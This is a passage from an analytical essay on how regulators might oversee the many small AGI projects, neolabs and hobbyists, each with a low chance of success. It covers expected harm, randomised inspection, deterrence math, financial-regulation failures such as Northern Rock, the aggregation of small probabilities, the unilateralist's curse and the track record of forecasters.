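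The dispute matters less to a regulator who counts only people alive today. If the first trade started from a single death and each trade multiplied the deaths by ten, about ten trades would reach the whole world population, and the chance of those deaths would still be 99%. The harm could then grow no further, so the trades couldn't lead such a regulator from a certain death to a one-in-10^21 chance of something worse. This limit comes from the number of people, so it holds even if the last billion deaths would matter as much as the first.

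### Which long shots to dismiss

Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates chances of around one in a thousand from chances of around one in ten billion. Safety regulators routinely deal with the larger ones, and anyone who ignored them would struggle to justify many ordinary rules about aircraft, dams or medicines. If a neolab has a one-in-a-thousand chance of building an AGI that would kill everyone, that is 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, and caring about them doesn't require fanaticism. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a helmet or a seatbelt against small risks isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large reward. It describes the temptation to disregard a chance altogether in a discussion of odds of about 10^-20.

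A claim's conflict with what people know about the world may be a better reason to ignore it than its small odds. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if both offers have the same expected value, he would ignore only the stranger. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits what people know about the world, whereas the magic could work only if their best understanding of it were badly wrong.

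By that test, a regulator can ignore someone who says spirits are dictating the code for an AGI. A programmer using recognisable methods on a home computer is more like the snow example. His success would be astonishing, but it wouldn't contradict physics, so his odds still matter.

For a person picked at random from everyone online, the 2012 thread's upper limit of 10^-10 seems low enough to ignore. But comparing expected harm leads to nearly the same conclusion without a cut-off. In a Pascal's mugging, the tiny chance comes with a far larger payoff than any alternative. A hobbyist's AGI and a leading project's AGI have the same worst outcome, the destruction of humanity and its future, so the hobbyist's tiny chance of success makes his expected harm far lower. Unless others have already examined the leading project very thoroughly, even someone who refuses to ignore tiny chances should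 spend the next hour of scrutiny on it.

The view therefore justifies ignoring outlandish claims, and individuals who show no sign of having better than about a one in ten billion chance of building AGI. It doesn't justify ignoring a funded company with an unusual technique, or hobbyists as a class. It also doesn't justify ignoring harmful by-products such as hacking tools, which a project may be much more likely to produce than AGI.

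## The case for a light check on everyone

Choosing projects by their odds of success, the harm they would do or their response to scrutiny requires estimates that may be badly wrong. In the earlier example of three leaders and a hundred long shots, underrating one project nearly tripled the remaining expected harm. People who distrust such estimates would ask a little of every project, look closely at a few chosen at random, and examine others more thoroughly when warning signs appear.

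Regulators' own risk rankings can be unreliable. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, explain that departments within an agency may exaggerate the risks they handle to get more money, while an agency may rate only as many risks high as it has the staff to manage. If riskier firms pay higher fees, the agency has a reason to rate more firms as risky. Ratings also go out of date, for example when a factory changes its chemicals or a good manager leaves. A neolab can grow so fast that a regulator who rates it once a year might miss its entire growth.

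### What a light check would include

The first part is registration, which tells a regulator who is trying to build AGI and how to reach them. Each project would also fill in a short form, which might ask:

- what kind of system it is trying to build, and by what method
- how much computing it uses
- whether the system can change its own code or training
- whether it plans to publish the weights
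- who can shut the system down.

The regulator would announce in advance which answers or events lead to a closer review. These triggers might include raising $100 million, training with more than 10^24 operations, or refusing to answer. Employees would have a confidential way to report concerns and legal protection against dismissal for using it.

Suppose 2,000 projects register. Spending an hour reading each form would take about 250 working days, and visiting 100 projects for four and a half days each would take another 450. A little over three full-time inspectors could do this work in a year. In the earlier example, a check of that length on every long shot roughly halved the remaining harm, but only because we assumed each check worked very well.

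No recent proposal goes this far, though several contain parts of the scheme. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) discuss developers who modify someone else's model, from individuals to large corporations. These would include a long-shot project that builds on an open-weight model. Governments could require downstream developers to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. But Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, and regulate downstream developers only if they could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They worry about the number of downstream developers and the burden on small ones.

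*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes more demanding checks on fewer people. Under an agreement restricting some AI research, organisations and individuals with a significant risk of doing that research would declare themselves and accept monitoring. An AI could screen their code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations, so human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. If this worked, inspectors could check a three-person company every week for very little money. According to the paper, though, it is hard to confirm that the screening happens every time, and a developer might trick the AI.

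California requires every frontier developer, even one with little revenue, to provide a report that includes a way to contact the developer and the model's intended uses, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. European Union negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to change the registration duties for high-risk AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. That category depends mainly on what a system is used for, such as hiring, so it would miss most people trying to build AGI at home.

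### Why choose at random

A developer who knows the criteria for inspection can often stay just outside them. Random selection means that nobody is safe from a visit. Suppose a developer gains b by skipping a safety test. If an inspector catches the developer, the gain is lost and there is a further cost, f. When the probability of inspection is r, the developer expects to gain (1 − r) × b and lose r × f. Skipping the test stops being worthwhile when

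r > b/(b + f).

If b = 1 and f = 9, inspecting more than 10% of developers removes the incentive to skip the test. If f is only 1, more than 50% must be inspected. These figures assume that inspectors always notice a missing test. If they notice only half the time, the required rates double to 20% and 100%, so with the smaller penalty, inspecting every developer would only just be enough.

Developers also have to know that inspections happen. Black and Baldwin say that publicity can make random inspections an effective deterrent. OSHA did not announce its list, and the list seems to have deterred hardly anyone.

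The formula works only for people who weigh costs and benefits. A programmer who is sure his AGI will be harmless skips tests because he sees no need for them, not to save money. Inspectors would have to find him, and with a 10% chance of visiting him each year, they would have only a 41% chance of doing so within five years.

Random visits also let inspectors estimate how common a problem is. If they visit only suspicious projects, they learn nothing about the rest. If they visit 20 projects at random and find no serious problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all projects have a problem they would have recognised. That is weak reassurance about AGI, where one project could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it would show whether the form was missing many problems. A lottery also takes almost no time to run, which is one reason some research funders use lotteries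 for grants.

### Companies that can't pay

The f in the formula is what a developer would lose, which may be much less than the fine written in the law. Lawyers call people who can't pay what they owe *judgment-proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage. They can lose at most $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 of liability has no effect on their choices.

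Suppose skipping a test saves $1 million and the fine is $9 million. Deterring a company that can pay the fine takes a 10% chance of inspection. Deterring one that could lose only $1 million takes a 50% chance, and one that could lose only $250,000 takes 80%. So a light check on everyone would have to inspect some of the smallest companies most often. But small projects may also save less by skipping tests. Deterring a hobbyist who saves $1,000 and could lose $9,000 takes the same 10% chance as deterring the company that can pay the full fine.

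Even the richest developer would be judgment-proof after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so it makes more sense to penalise a missing precaution than to wait for the harm. Shavell finds something similar in ordinary accident law. Strict liability makes careful people less likely to have to pay, but a negligence rule frees them from liability altogether if they take proper care, so even people who couldn't cover the damage may choose to be careful. A negligence rule may therefore work better for developers with few assets than the strict liability that Aguirre proposed.

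Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. It works well if the insurer can see how careful a developer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the developer may become less careful, since the insurer will pay for any harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring insurance or a minimum amount of money may wrongly keep out people with few assets.

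A government could also make investors liable. This might work for neolabs, whose investors often have both money and influence over the company. For a hobbyist without investors, the threat of prison might be the only penalty severe enough. But Shavell notes in his 1986 article that criminal penalties burden society, and few people would want to imprison a harmless hobbyist for not returning a form.

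### Farms, septic tanks and dry cleaners

Environmental regulators have long dealt with thousands of sites that are each unlikely to do much damage. Black and Baldwin surveyed the agencies for England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Most of them used the same methods for low-risk sites as for dangerous ones, but less often or less intensively. Staff thought advice and assistance worked best. They also thought prosecution was quite effective, though they rarely used it. They thought simply sending out information was less effective.

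Some agencies saved time by using other people's inspections. The Environment Agency in England and Wales had visited pig and poultry farms twice a year. Under a scheme that began in 2010, it cut its visits to one every three years, and companies that already checked the farms for supermarkets inspected them annually and sent the agency the results. Officials said the scheme was working well, though it was still very new. Several American states had firms such as dry cleaners and petrol stations certify their own compliance, backed by random and targeted inspections, and compliance improved. That is the closest precedent for a light check on AI projects, but the hazards at those businesses are better understood than those of AI, and inspectors know what to look for, such as a leaking tank.

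Checking everyone can also mean checking each one very rarely. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years, or about 7% of firms a year. If it had chosen firms at random, deterring one would have required a fine of 13.5 times its yearly gain from breaking the rules. The regulator had turned to other ways of influencing small businesses, because ranking by risk left it with a huge number of firms that all looked alike. A regulator of AGI projects might have the same trouble with hundreds of hobbyists whose odds of success all look tiny.

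Inspectors also need some freedom to go beyond their instructions. When the Health and Safety Executive began to organise visits around set topics, some inspectors felt unable to act on dangers that their instructions didn't cover. An inspector of AGI projects with a fixed checklist could notice something alarming and have nowhere to record it.

### Banks scored by impact and probability

Scoring can go wrong, as it did at Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA scored firms by multiplying the harm a firm's failure could do by the probability of that failure, much like expected harm, p × h. Pryor describes four levels of supervision, from a close and continuous relationship for the top group to little or no individual contact for the bottom one.

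Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, needed emergency support from the Bank of England in September 2007. Eighteen months earlier, a panel at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had given it the lightest supervision and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors didn't have to give such panels any developed financial analysis, The Independent reported. The panel therefore couldn't see how heavily the bank relied on borrowing from the money markets, its main weakness.

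The Royal Bank of Scotland failed a year later, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse. Here the supervisors had mostly followed the rules, and the rules were at fault. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that supervisors had rated none of the largest British banks "High" for probability until May 2008. They relied too much on what managers told them, and examined a bank's controls in detail only if they had specific evidence of a problem. They could hardly get that evidence without examining the controls. Random inspections might have supplied it, so they are a useful addition to any scheme based on warning signs.

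The FSA also rewarded well-run, cooperative firms with less supervision, which it called a "regulatory dividend". It gave one to the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2006 and 2007. If a lottery decided which AI companies to inspect, a company couldn't avoid inspection by being polite and well organised.

But the same report is also a warning about checking everyone. The FSA oversaw tens of thousands of small firms as well as the giant banks, and its senior managers spent much of their attention on how firms treated customers. It assigned only about six people to a bank as large as HSBC. Three inspectors for 2,000 AGI projects would cost little, but a regulator whose director spent every week on disputes with hobbyists could neglect the leading projects.

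The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, had the opposite problem with London Capital & Finance, a small company that sold bonds to the public. The company was one of about 50,000 firms the regulator watched under a "limited strategy", according to Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report*. By the time inspectors arrived unannounced in December 2018, it had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people. Its administrators later estimated investors might get back as little as a quarter of their money.

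Callers had warned the regulator that they suspected fraud. In the *Gloster Report*, the former judge Elizabeth Gloster concluded that the regulator failed to respond properly because its policies for handling such information were deficient and an official who dealt with one of the company's applications was inadequately trained. A summary published by the FCA adds that the regulator had enough legal power to intervene. It had a register, the power to inspect and a phone line for complaints, which make up most of a light check, but it lacked a reliable way to get a warning to somebody who understood it and would act.

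### Routine forms and missing projects

Forms easily become routine for the people who fill them in and those who read them. At the FSA, a central department processed banks' regular returns and told supervisors only about breaches and other signs of risk, which made supervisors pay less attention to the figures. Random visits also help here, because an inspector can compare the form with what the project is doing. It may also be easier to punish a developer for lying on a form than to prove that a complicated safety decision was negligent.

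A one-hour form is a small burden even for somebody working alone, but a visit of four and a half days could use up a week's holiday for a hobbyist with a full-time job. Inspectors could start with a video call and visit only if something in it worried them. They could also exempt anyone who only uses AI products, since if every student with a coding project had to file a form, the few forms worth reading would be hard to find.

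The confidential channel for staff would be least useful in the smallest projects. A one-person project has no colleague to report it. In a team of three, the founder would probably guess who had complained, even if the law required confidentiality.

The most serious objection is that the projects most worth finding may never register. Regulators in other fields often use indirect evidence, such as tests of river water downstream of a factory, or fish market sales that show whether boats obey the rules at sea. An AI regulator could compare its register with cloud companies' lists of large customers. This would find a secretive neolab that rents thousands of chips, but not a programmer with a new idea and a home computer. It wouldn't find projects abroad either, unless other governments helped. A registration requirement would still make it easier to act against a secret project once somebody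 discovered it, because failing to register would be an offence.

A shallow check might do harm if people mistook it for a safety certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that almost everyone would be worse off if developers got broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that relatively few organisations are qualified to do deep assessments inside AI companies, so the people making the random visits would probably have less experience. A regulator could reduce the danger by publishing exactly what each inspection covered, giving no legal protection for it, and forbidding companies to advertise registration as approval.

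## How many small chances add up

A light check on every project is worthwhile only if the unlikely projects are a serious danger as a group. People who agree on each project's odds of success can still disagree about the danger from the group, because it also depends on how many projects there are and whether they tend to succeed together.

Suppose n projects each have success odds p, and no project's result affects another's. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

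1 − (1 − p)^n.

For illustration, suppose there are 119 projects, the number of neolabs in the Leonis count. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, there is an 11% chance that at least one does. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 70%. If a million people work alone, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, there is about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds.

When n × p is well below 1, the chance that at least one project succeeds is close to n × p, which is also the expected number of successes. Ten times as many projects then give about ten times the chance. As n × p grows, the chance falls further below the expected number. At 1% each, 119 projects have 1.19 successes on average, but the chance of at least one is only about 70%, because sometimes two or three succeed and 30% of the time none does.

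### Long shots and leaders compared

Suppose there are also three leaders, each with a 20% chance of success, and all the projects are independent. There is then a 49% chance that at least one leader succeeds, and the expected number of successes among the leaders is 0.6.

| Long shots | Chance that at least one succeeds | Share of all expected successes | Chance that one succeeds and no leader does |
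|---|---|---|---|
| 119 at 0.1% each | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| 119 at 1% each | 70% | 66% | 36% |
| A million at 10^-7 each | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| A million at 10^-10 each | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.005% |

At 0.1% each, the 119 long shots together have a little over half the expected successes of a single leader. At 1% each, they have twice as many as all three leaders combined. The 1% figure is generous, and if only 30 of the long shots aim at AGI, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 70% to 26%. The estimate for hobbyists assumes there are a million of them and depends almost entirely on which of the 2012 thread's figures one believes, if anyone can estimate such odds at all.

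A large total is a better argument for measures that reach all the projects at once than for examining each one. Such measures could include safeguards in the models they download or limits on the computing they can rent. Spending an hour on each of a million hobbyists would take about 500 people a full year, and even if each hobbyist has a 10^-7 chance of success, together they have only half the expected successes of one leader.

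The table also treats the long shots' chances as independent of whether the leaders fail. But many neolabs are betting that today's language models will reach a limit. If long shots could succeed only when every leader had failed, 119 of them at 0.1% each would add 11 percentage points to the chance that somebody builds AGI, instead of 6.

### Projects that share an approach

Long shots may also depend on one another, because several can rely on the same technique. Suppose all 119 share an approach with a 5% chance of working, and if it works, each project independently has a 2% chance of success. Each project's overall chance is still 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.05 × (1 − 0.98^119) = 4.5%, compared with 11% if the projects are fully independent. The expected number of successes hasn't changed, so when any project succeeds, an average of 2.6 do.

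*The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes the same effect in software that runs 100 searches at once. If ten independent searches each have a 20% chance of solving a puzzle within a day, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. This calculation works well for easy puzzles but badly for hard ones, where the searches get stuck on the same faults, and building AGI is presumably more like a hard puzzle.

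Investors in medicine face this problem too. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* (Lo, 2021) describes a hypothetical fund that backs 150 cancer drugs, each with a 5% chance of success. If the drugs succeed or fail independently, there is a 98% chance that at least three succeed, which makes the fund safe enough to borrow money against. But if all 150 targeted the same biological mechanism, and there was a 50% chance that this mechanism had nothing to do with the disease, the chance of at least three successes would be at most 50%.

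The neolabs' bets look fairly similar. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds that start-ups looking beyond language models mostly work on world models, which predict how an environment will change, or on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A smaller group combines language models with explicit rules. Huxiu sorts the nine fast-growing companies it covers into three categories: AI that people can customise, AI for the physical world, and attempts at the next basic technique.

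Self-improvement has become another popular approach. When Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) appeared in January, Richard Socher was raising money for a company to pursue self-improvement. He had raised $650 million by May, and Discovery Loop and Noeri launched later in the year. Many companies also have founders with similar backgrounds and an investor in common. According to the Sina Tech version of the Leonis report, many American founders used to work at Google, OpenAI or Meta, and Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 companies.

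The projects are probably less alike than these labels suggest, though. Some world models generate realistic video, while AMI Labs, former Meta scientist Yann LeCun's company, wants a model that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, so one could work even if the other fails. AMI's chief executive predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. If the 119 projects were divided equally among three approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 8%.

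### When only the first success matters

Whether clustering makes the long shots less dangerous depends on what happens after the first success. If the first AGI kills everyone, or its owners stop anyone else from building one, only the chance of at least one success matters, and a shared approach cuts that chance by more than half. If each AGI can do separate damage, the later ones matter too.

Suppose an AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only the first AGI can cause one, the risk is 1.1% when the projects are independent and 0.45% when they share an approach. If every AGI can cause one, the risk is 1.2% when the projects are independent and 1.1% when they share an approach. If the harms add up, like money stolen by different systems, sharing an approach doesn't change the expected total. Adding up p × h across projects assumes this last case.

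Clustering also affects where a regulator should look next. In the shared-approach example, one success would show that the technique works, and the chance of success for each project still trying it would rise from 0.1% to 2%. A regulator with a list of projects by technique could quickly identify which ones to visit.

Failures can also raise or lower the odds for the remaining projects. If 60 of the 119 projects had tried the shared approach and failed, the odds for each of the others would fall to about 0.03%. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) models a different situation, where at most one of several research projects can succeed. If exactly one of 119 projects were certain to work and each was equally likely to be that one, 60 failures would double the odds for each of the rest, from 0.8% to 1.7%. If a neolab failed because it ran out of money, its failure is weak evidence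 about anyone else's technique.

### A few projects with most of the odds

Real projects don't have equal odds. Suppose five of the 119 have a 2% chance each, and the other 114 have about 0.017% each. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success is still about 11%. But an examiner who knows which five they are can cover 84% of the long shots' expected successes by examining only those five. If the odds were equal, examining five projects would cover only 4%.

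*Cancer megafunds with in silico and in vitro validation* gives an example of 150 drug programmes with an average success rate of 5%, where half have a 10% chance of success and the other half have none. Anyone who could identify the half with no chance could expect the same number of drugs from the other 75 programmes.

Investors think the odds of commercial success are very uneven. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined valuation of AI research labs at $1.68 trillion. Companies building general-purpose frontier models account for 93.6% of that, nearly all of it in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Valuations reflect expected profits, so they are at best a rough guide to who will build AGI.

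Forecasts differ widely even among the richest neolabs. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* estimates when six of them will first have a frontier model, meaning roughly one of the world's five best. The median date is April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence and June 2039 for AMI Labs.

FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027. It gives Reflection AI and Thinking Machines the same chance by the middle of 2028, and Discovery Loop by June 2029. If these chances are independent, there is at least a 34% chance that one or more of the four will have a frontier model by mid-2029. But a frontier model isn't AGI, and FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious.

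Evaluators looking for an underrated neolab can also duplicate each other's work. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) imagines eight people looking for a prize in one of sixteen boxes. Each person can open one box and gets a clue that names the right box 20% of the time.

| How the eight people search | Chance that someone finds the prize |
|---|---|
| Each follows their own clue | 83% |
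| They pool the clues and all open the likeliest box | 38% |
| They pool the clues and open the eight likeliest boxes | 86% |
| They ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 50% |

Pooling clues makes the best guess much better, but the improvement is wasted if everyone then acts on the same guess. Eight evaluators who read the same news and all visit the same fashionable start-up would do better to divide up the list of projects. Duplication matters less at a leading company, where a second evaluator may well find a flaw that the first one missed.

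### What failed projects leave behind

A project can fail and still help another one succeed. Thinking Machines, the neolab of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that three members of its founding team returned to OpenAI in January, after another co-founder left for Meta. They suggest neolabs lose people because these labs can't match the big companies' pay, may lack enough computing power and often have few products.

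By August, a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, was leaving, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

Technology also moves to the big companies. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reports that Google licensed the chatbot company's language model and hired its two founders and some of its researchers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) puts the deal at $2.7 billion. One founder, Noam Shazeer, has since moved to OpenAI, where, according to Transformer, he will study new designs for AI models.

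Ideas may also be lost. In September, Microsoft AI absorbed AI Frontiers, a Microsoft research group of about 50 people. Langford (2026), who helped to organise the group, complains in *The End of AI Frontiers* that the new managers believe in making models bigger and are "aggressively not research". But the group had already published several methods for designing and training models, which other developers can use whatever Microsoft does.

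These by-products could matter as much as the neolabs' own chances. Suppose each of the 119 has a 10% chance of producing an idea that raises one leader's odds by a percentage point. That adds 119 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.119 expected successes, as many as the neolabs would have themselves at 0.1% each. The extra danger would arise at the leaders, which is another reason to watch them. Closing a reckless neolab may also remove less danger than its own p × h, because its staff can take their methods elsewhere.

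### Newcomers

n should include every project that tries during the period, including those that have not started yet. Suppose 119 projects are running at any time, and each closes after five years and is replaced by a new one. Over ten years, 238 projects will have tried. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 21%, compared with 11% for the first 119 projects alone.

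Later projects may also start with better odds. Joshi and colleagues write that open-weight developers have reproduced every advance in model design from the past three years, so newcomers can build on them. Computing power is available too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It thinks their share could grow much larger within a few years, which would make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

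### The most optimistic developer decides

More developers also make it more likely that one of them will do something harmful by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everybody, and each goes ahead only if the step seems good on balance. A harmful step will happen if just one of them misjudges it. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

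In their model, the step has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one with probability 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − F(−V)^N.

This is the earlier formula with the chance of a misjudgment in place of p. Suppose V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would take the step 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that someone does is about 50%, and with 119, someone is practically certain to. Even if V = −3, so that a person would have to be wrong by three standard deviations, the chance with 119 people is 15%.

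Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is one such step, because 118 careful developers can't undo one developer's release. The curse probably also affects who tries to build AGI. People who think it is too dangerous stay out, so those who go ahead are more likely to have underestimated the danger. Unlike the teams in the race model, they may not be trying to beat anyone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share what they know before acting. If they can't, each should ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, each person should go ahead only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 when there are two people, or more than 1 when there are four.

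*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the idea to discourage people from acting alone. Too much caution does harm, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block a good step. If five regulators could each veto a release with a true value of +1, and their errors followed the same distribution, there would be a 58% chance of at least one veto. Requiring developers to consult others before publishing weights would therefore be safer than giving everyone they consult a veto.

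## Whether anyone can tell which projects will succeed

Adding up the projects' small chances of success requires an estimate of each project's odds. People inside the leading AI companies have made such estimates about their rivals, and several of those estimates now look poor.

### What insiders said about their rivals

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in February 2018. According to OpenAI (2024), he put its probability of success at 0 when he left. That December, he told co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", the chance that OpenAI would be relevant to Google and its laboratory DeepMind was 0%, "Not 1%" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*). He also told them that month that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

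OpenAI is now one of the strongest developers, but the December email wasn't clearly wrong, because OpenAI later raised billions. The February estimate of 0 looks worse, though we know of it from OpenAI, which Musk has sued.

Estimates of what AGI would cost also changed quickly. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but by early 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions every year. In an email that July, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The builders' own figure rose more than tenfold in less than two years, so an outsider who infers a company's odds from its budget could be badly wrong.

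Insiders have also changed their minds about who is ahead. In 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, though it might not pass 50% within two or three years. In late 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. OpenAI then took the lead with ChatGPT, but by December 2025 Altman was worried enough about Google and Anthropic to declare a "code red", according to TelecomLive's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman*.

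Altman has also dismissed would-be competitors. In June 2023 an investor in India asked him whether three very clever engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) quotes his answer that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", though he added that it was their job to try anyway. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. It had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said had cost $5.6 million to train. Others dispute that figure, but Altman himself called R1 impressive.

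In early February Altman replied that people had perhaps taken his "totally hopeless" remark out of context. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable* reports that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He had a point, since DeepSeek was much bigger than three engineers, and the cost of a training run leaves out salaries, equipment and failed experiments. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was also 130 days behind the best closed models. Still, a regulator who had taken Altman's remark literally might not have looked at DeepSeek.

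These stories are a selected sample. The clip of Altman spread a year and a half after he spoke because DeepSeek had just succeeded, and Musk's emails became public through his legal dispute with OpenAI. If people dismiss 1,000 projects and 990 fail, journalists will write about the ten that succeed.

Correct dismissals are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill. FinalState's readers doubted that he would build AGI within a year, and there is no sign that he did. Yudkowsky had written earlier that he didn't panic when yet another project promised general intelligence within five years, and those projects didn't deliver it. Suppose someone thought the 2% estimate for FinalState and Yudkowsky's estimate of two in ten million were equally likely to be right. After FinalState failed, that person should still give the 2% estimate a 49.5% chance of being right, because failure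 was very likely under both estimates.

### The four largest projects of 2020

The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues allows a fairer test because it listed the projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. Of the four largest, OpenAI and DeepMind (which merged with Google Brain in 2023) are now among the world's strongest developers. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, closed without building AGI.

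Headcount was a useful guide, because the four largest of the 72 projects included both OpenAI and DeepMind. Four projects chosen at random would have had a 1 in 426 chance of including both. But the other two were brain simulators, so dividing scrutiny equally among the four would have put half of it on them. It would also have missed Anthropic, which didn't exist yet.

Suppose someone had predicted that none of the 72 projects would be among the top three developers by the end of 2026. They would have been right about 70 of them, or 97%, and wrong about the two that mattered most. Predictions can therefore be mostly correct and still be useless to a regulator.

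### Two ways to be good at forecasting

Researchers usually measure two separate forecasting skills. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail.

Suppose ten of 100 projects will succeed. One forecaster gives every project a 10% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Another gives 90% to the ten that succeed and 80% to the rest. The second forecaster discriminates perfectly, ranking every success above every failure, but is badly calibrated, because those forecasts add up to 81 expected successes. An examiner choosing which ten projects to visit needs the second forecaster, while a government deciding how many examiners to hire would do better with the first.

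A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The *Brier score* measures both skills together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. In this example, the forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, and the one with the perfect ranking scores 0.58. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

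### Experts who rule things out

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts, which lasted almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. A review of the later book *Superforecasting* reports results for 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain didn't.

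This is poor calibration, but the experts had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Events they considered sure things happened about 73% of the time, nearly five times as often as events they had all but ruled out. According to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper using data from the same project, reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

Tetlock's 15% rate doesn't apply to the AGI projects that experts dismiss. At that rate, about 18 of the 119 neolabs would build AGI. Each of his questions had three possible answers, so a random guess was right a third of the time, whereas an AGI project picked at random is far less likely to succeed. For very small chances, experts who used whole points on his scale also had to choose between 0% and 10%, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million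 chance.

People tend to overestimate their own projects' chances of success. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey emailed to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, of whom 740 replied. By the time of the analysis, 104 of those trials had results. The investigators had given them a 59.6% chance of a positive result on average, but only 43.3% had one. The investigators were moderately good at ranking the trials that would succeed above those that wouldn't (AUC 0.76), but their Brier score was 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%.

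They did much worse on timing. On average they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on schedule, but only 13% did, and their AUC of 0.55 was close to chance. A founder who says AGI is two years away is making a similar forecast about a task no one has completed.

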